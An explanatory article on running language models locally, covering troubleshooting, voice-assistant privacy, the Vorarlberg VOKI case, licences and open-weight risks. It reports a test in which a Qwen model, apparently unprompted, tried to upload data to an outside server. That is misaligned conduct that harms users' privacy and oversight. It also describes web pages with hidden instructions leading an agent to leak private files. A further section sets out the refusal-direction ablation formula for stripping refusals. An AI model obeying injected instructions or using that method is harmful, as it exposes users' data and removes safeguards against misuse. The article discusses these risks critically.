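The most common problem is that the model runs partly or wholly on the processor without any error message. Answers come slowly, and the processor is busy while the graphics card is mostly idle. In *Here is what Qwen 3.5 still cannot answer*, a user got about 13 tokens per second from Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, while owners of large graphics cards that held the whole model reported 50 to 60. The cause may be a missing driver, a runtime version that doesn't support the card, or a model that is too big for it. In Ollama, `ollama ps` shows how much of the model is on the graphics card. When llama.cpp starts, it lists the layers it has placed there.

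A context that is too short is harder to spot. Some runtimes drop the oldest tokens when the context is full, so the model loses the beginning of a long document, or an agent loses its task halfway through. You can check by putting an invented code word in the first line of a long document and asking for it at the end. If the model can't find it, a longer context may help, but the maximum isn't always the best setting, because a longer context takes more memory. KopfKrieg (2025) also warns in *Smol Language Models* that things are more likely to go wrong as the context grows.

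When an agent describes an action but no files change, the cause is often the chat template, which the runtime uses to turn messages and tool requests into a single text for the model to continue. If the template doesn't match the format the model learned in training, the harness may treat a tool request as ordinary text. Sleeping Robots found a template for Flash Next that stopped with an error when a harness requested "high" or "minimal" reasoning. Pi, OpenCode and Claude Code then received empty replies and retried endlessly. A corrected template solved the problem.

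An agent can also get stuck because the model never stops reasoning, which changing the template won't fix. Asking the model the same question in the runtime's own chat window helps to distinguish this from a template problem. If the model answers normally there, the problem is probably in the harness or its connection. If it keeps reasoning there too, a lower reasoning setting or a limit on answer length is the better fix.

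## Privacy, independence and openness: do the arguments hold?

The October episode on building a voice assistant has a chapter called "Warum überhaupt ein lokaler Sprachassistent?" ("Why have a local voice assistant at all?"), which lasts 58 seconds according to the chapter times Spaan reproduced. The chapter list doesn't include the answer, and the published descriptions contain no case for privacy, independence or openness in Janssen's own words. Others have made that case. IUNO's *Local AI How To* (2026), a handout for a networking event in June, argues that cloud services store what people type, may train on it and tie them to one provider. It adds that with a local model everything stays on the machine, there are no logs, and the user can swap models freely.

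The claim about logs is too strong. Chat programs such as LM Studio and Open WebUI save conversations to disk so that the user can reopen them. These logs belong to the user, but anyone who gets hold of an unencrypted laptop can read them.

### The path of a voice command

A microphone in the living room is a demanding test of the privacy argument. Home Assistant's *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025) divides the work into three steps: turning speech into text, working out what the speaker wants, and speaking a reply. Users can choose a different program for each. Parau, in *Building a privacy-focused home assistant*, follows a command through a home-made version:

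1. A tablet listens for a wake word such as "Hey Jarvis" and records the command that follows.
2. It sends the recording to Home Assistant, which passes it to a speech recognition model and gets text back.
3. Home Assistant tries to interpret the text with its built-in rules. Only if that fails does it put the text into a prompt for the language model.
4. The language model answers in a structured format, and Home Assistant carries out the action, such as turning on a light.
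5. A speech generator turns the reply into audio, which the tablet plays.

All of these steps can run inside the house. The October episode compares two programs for the second step. Speech-to-Phrase recognises a limited set of sentences built around the devices in the home, so it runs on very modest hardware. Whisper, a downloadable model from OpenAI, transcribes free speech but needs more computing power. The episode uses the add-on Home LLM to connect Home Assistant to local language model runtimes.

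Linux Pro Magazine's *Voice control with Home Assistant's Assist feature* says that speakers from Google, Amazon and Apple do almost all their processing in the cloud. This slightly overstates Apple's reliance on the cloud, since newer iPhones have recognised speech for many Siri requests on the device since 2021. Amazon, by contrast, withdrew a setting in March 2025 that had let owners of some Echo speakers keep their recordings at home.

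Home Assistant falls between these two cases. In *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), its developers say their goal is a "local, open, and private voice assistant", but users can connect the assistant to a cloud model as well as a local one.

| Set-up | What leaves the house |
|---|---|
| All steps local | Nothing for a command such as "lights off"; weather and streamed music still need the internet |
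| Local speech recognition, cloud language model | The text of the command, with the names and states of the devices the model may control |
| Typical smart speaker | The recording of the command |

The mixed set-up keeps the user's voice at home, but it is only partly private, because the provider can tell from a list of devices and their states whether anyone is in.

Using a local model to control a house protects privacy but gives worse results. *SmartEdge Assistant*, a Swiss student project by Homberger and Hintermann (2025), tested local models of 0.5 to 34 billion weights on this task. Larger models did better, and OpenAI's GPT-5, a cloud model included for comparison, did best, though not perfectly. The local models needed expensive consumer hardware and responded slowly. By contrast, a hobbyist reports in *Home Assistant Voice Control With a $56 GPU and Local Machine Learning* (2026)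 that a local model on a used 8 GB graphics card was "smart and fast enough".

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The hobbyist judged a basic system by everyday use, and simple commands may not reach the language model if the built-in rules handle them first. Homberger and Hintermann also found that the model wasn't always the weak point, and that better tools and more context about the house would help. For lights and timers, then, users give up little with a local assistant. The October episode spends a minute and a half comparing its assistant with Siri, Alexa and Google, but the chapter list doesn't include a verdict.

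### What can still get out

A file of weights can't open an internet connection, but the programs used with it can. A runtime normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Someone who wants to use the model from a phone has to open the runtime to the home network, and the common runtimes don't require a password unless the user sets one. If the router then lets outside traffic through, strangers can use the model too. The risk is greater in a smart home, since whoever controls the assistant may also control the blinds or the front door.

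A harness with web access sends its search terms to a search engine, and those terms may contain details from a private document. A web page can also contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user. Even a model running entirely on the user's own graphics card might then read a private file and send it to a stranger.

*Lokale KI ist nicht neutral* ("Local AI is not neutral"; Januschewsky, 2026) recounts a security test by the Canadian AI company Cohere of Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, the larger model from the channel's November episode. Without being instructed to, the model tried to upload data to an Alibaba cloud server in Beijing. The test environment blocked the connection, and no data left. This single test shows that an agent can attempt an upload nobody asked for, but it doesn't establish that the model spies on its users, because Cohere competes with Alibaba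 and couldn't fully explain the behaviour. The remedy is a firewall rule that lets the agent reach only the addresses it needs. It works whether the cause is a hidden intention, a malicious web page or a mistake.

The channel has given security more time as its assistants have gained abilities. Security takes up 34 seconds of the October episode. According to the chapters on s3n🧩net, it takes up three and a half minutes of Rumpler's mid-November episode, whose full title calls AI in the smart home "gruselig und gut" (creepy and good).

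### DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek's weights and the law

When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, many people installed its app. Whatever they type there goes to the company, which stores it in China, according to its privacy policy. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because of these transfers. But anyone can download, change and pass on the model's weights, as Weber (2025) explained to newspaper readers in February in *Offene KI an der Weltspitze* ("Open AI at the top of the world"), and a question typed into a local copy never reaches DeepSeek. At the time, heise online recommended LM Studio to people who didn't want to use DeepSeek's website or app.

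A downloaded model still keeps what training put into it, though. heise online also noted that the downloadable version avoids discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

Running a model locally doesn't settle the legal side either. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, so most home users needn't worry about it. A medical practice, a sports club or a freelancer with client files has no such exemption. Even with a local model, they need a legal basis for processing other people's data, and they have to tell those people about it, secure the computer and respond to deletion requests. Running the model locally does spare them a contract with an outside AI provider and the problem of sending data abroad.

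Heidelberg University's *Service YoKI* therefore concludes a little too quickly that staff can use the platform in line with data protection rules because of where the servers are, since location is only one of several conditions. Training data is another open question. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised organisations to assess whether a model's developer had used personal data unlawfully. That is hard to do when the developer doesn't publish the training data, as is the case for most models a home user is likely to download.

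### Independent of whom?

Providers can change a cloud model at any time, and users can lose access to it. The University of Cologne's *Wie offen geht LLM?* (2025) ("How open can an LLM be?") lists both as problems for research. IVSZ's Hungarian guide *LLM modellek lokális futtatása* ("Running LLMs locally") cites the fact that Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos became unavailable in 2026 as a further reason to depend less on hosted models.

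The best-supported argument for local models is that no provider can withdraw or alter a file on the user's own disk. Users don't have to trust anyone's promises about this, and researchers can rerun an experiment years later on the same weights. The University of Zurich also presents local models to researchers as a way to work without depending on cloud services.

But the file doesn't improve, and it contains nothing from after its training, so the user still depends on someone to publish a newer one. For followers of the channel, that is mostly Alibaba, which makes Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Qwen 3.8 Flash Next. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, these files would keep working, but no newer versions would follow.

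Other suppliers include the French company Mistral, which Mittelstaedt describes in *Wer entwickelt KI-Modelle* ("Who develops AI models") as Europe's largest and most successful AI laboratory, with a focus on open-weight models. Even institutions that want independence don't necessarily choose Mistral. Heidelberg's platform, for example, lists an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, as the default and Alibaba's Qwen 3 as the alternative.

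The hardware is even less varied. The graphics cards and computers in the tests of the channel's recommended models contain chips from Nvidia, AMD or Apple, all American companies. A graphics card keeps working without its maker's approval, so owners depend on the maker only when they want a new one. People who run models locally are no longer subject to a cloud provider's daily decisions, but Europeans who do so still rely on American and Chinese technology.

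### The VOKI case

Vorarlberg, the westernmost state of Austria, tried to combine privacy and independence in an assistant for its civil servants. VOKI, short for "Die Vorarlberg KI", went into service on 30 September 2026. Grundner (2026) reported in *Das Land Vorarlberg bekommt sein eigenes "ChatGPT"* that about 2,400 employees would have access. The state had put a server in its own data centre and bought licences from headwAI, an Austrian company. No data would go to outside AI providers. The technical procurement cost about €85,000. According to Januschewsky, citing the public broadcaster ORF, headwAI's system used a Qwen model, though the version and size aren't public.

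Two weeks later VOKI was in the news for an ordinary mistake. It had said that a former governor from the conservative ÖVP belonged to the far-right FPÖ, as Kronen Zeitung's *Die peinlichen Pannen der Vorarlberger Landes-KI* (2026) ("The embarrassing mishaps of Vorarlberg's state AI") reported. In early November, when asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, VOKI replied that it couldn't provide information that China classes as sensitive. It also avoided questions about Taiwan.

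The tabloids called this propaganda in Heute's *KI des Landes Vorarlberg verbreitet China-Propaganda* (2026) and Kronen Zeitung's *Ländle-KI verbreitet munter chinesische Propaganda* (2026). A day later, Kronen Zeitung's *Chinesische Zensur in Vorarlberger Behörden-KI* (2026) ("Chinese censorship in Vorarlberg authorities' AI") reported demands for consequences. The state replied that it took possible distortions seriously but had never meant VOKI to be a search engine or a binding source of facts. It says it has since fixed the problem, but it has not disclosed how.

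Andreas Pichler, a reader from the town of Hard, thought the coverage unfair. In Vorarlberger Nachrichten's *Leserbrief* (2026), Pichler argues that American and European models have biases too, and that a refusal doesn't prove active propaganda. Pichler thinks it would be more useful to ask how reliably VOKI handles administrative documents. Pichler is right about the word "propaganda", because declining to answer is censorship and the reported answers don't praise the Chinese government. American models do have biases, but the comparison with them is weaker because VOKI's reply applied a foreign state's list of forbidden subjects inside an Austrian government office.

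Januschewsky, a consultant who checks such projects, worries more about distortions that nobody notices. A model that avoids Taiwan when asked directly might also drop a passage about it from a summary, or soften a phrase in a translation. Januschewsky suspects that a hidden instruction would fix answers to direct questions more reliably than answers to indirect ones. No one has shown that VOKI does this, but it is easy to check at home. A user can give the model a news report with a paragraph on Taiwan among several others, ask for a summary of each paragraph, and compare the summaries.

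As far as anyone knows, the promise about data held up. Vorarlberg says it isn't tied to a particular model, so it could replace Qwen and keep the server and the interface. With a cloud service, the provider would make that decision.

### What the licences allow

"Open" can mean permission to use a model or the ability to inspect how its developer made it. Four releases from 2025 show how widely the two can differ. Olmo 3 is a fully open model from Ai2, the institute that also developed OLMoE.

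| Model | Licence | Published training information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0: free use, including commercial | Amount of text (36 trillion tokens) and languages (119), but not the texts |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own terms, with restrictions | Types of source, including public Facebook and Instagram posts, but not the texts |
| Mistral Small 3 | Apache 2.0 | Very little |
| Olmo 3 | Apache 2.0 | The texts, the training code and intermediate versions of the model |

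Meta doesn't license its multimodal models (those that also process images) to people who live in the EU or companies based there, and all Llama 4 models are multimodal. A private user in Germany therefore has no licence to run one, though they may use somebody else's product that contains it. CorrelAid summarises the terms as a ban on commercial operation in the EU, which leaves out the restriction on private users.

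Licences apply to individual releases, so models in the same family can have different terms. In the older Qwen 2.5 series, the 7B version had an Apache licence, while the 3B version's licence allowed only research. Each model's download page shows its licence.

Heidelberg University lists transparency, reproducibility and independence from large technology companies as reasons to use open models in research. Of the four models, only Olmo 3 is fully transparent. Vorarlberg could not have traced the source of VOKI's refusal from Qwen's published information.

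### Weights that nobody can recall

A home user who dislikes a model's refusals can remove them, and heise online mentions modified DeepSeek models that do discuss Tiananmen. One method comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded a model's internal values, which are long lists of numbers, while it read harmful requests and while it read harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *r* that goes with refusing. With *r* scaled to length 1, they changed each weight matrix *W* that writes into those internal values:

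W′ = W − r rᵀ W

After this subtraction, the model can no longer write anything along the direction *r*. It largely stops refusing but keeps most of its other abilities. The method needs no new training and worked on 13 chat models of up to 72 billion weights.

The same subtraction removes a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack, which is the main objection to releasing weights. A cloud provider can quickly fix a weak safeguard and block users who abuse the service. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep relying on it, whether for honest work or for crime.

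Defenders of open weights answer that outsiders can examine the models for faults, as Arditi and colleagues did, and that competition from free models pushes closed ones to offer better prices and terms. Universities and individuals can also work with models they couldn't afford to train. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for judging open models by their added risk, meaning what an attacker can do with them beyond what closed models and a search engine already allow. They found too little research to measure this risk for most kinds of misuse.

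That is a sensible standard, but the answer changes as models improve. The added risk was easy to call small when open models wrote clumsy phishing emails. The case for release is still strong for a 27B model that runs on a gaming PC, and weaker for the largest models, which few people can run at home anyway. None of the episodes' chapter titles, including those Spaan reproduced for the November episode, mentions licences, censorship or misuse, though a presenter could have raised any of these in passing.

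### How far behind are they?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in October. A narrow gap helps anyone choosing a model, but it also shortens the time defenders have before equally strong hacking capabilities become available without safeguards.

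Neither figure describes a home computer. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series, had a trillion weights and would need about 600 GB at 4.85 bits each. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single high-end gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months before. That estimate is more than a year old, and Qwen 3.8 27B has since come close to much larger open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. Small models often do better on standard tests than in unfamiliar work, so the difference in daily use is probably larger than the difference in scores. They can also store fewer facts. In heise online's short test in 2025, the smaller models tended to invent more, and a 40 GB model gave by far the best answers but took 20 to 40 seconds to reply.

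The channel doesn't insist on local models. Rumpler's mid-November episode includes nine minutes on AI controlling a smart home "Lokal und Cloud". There is less evidence of Janssen's own position, since neither the descriptions nor the credits record which cloud models he uses or what he thinks of them. Viewers can use both kinds, because most harnesses can switch between a local and a cloud model. They can keep a tax return on their own computer and send a difficult programming problem with nothing private in it to a stronger cloud model.
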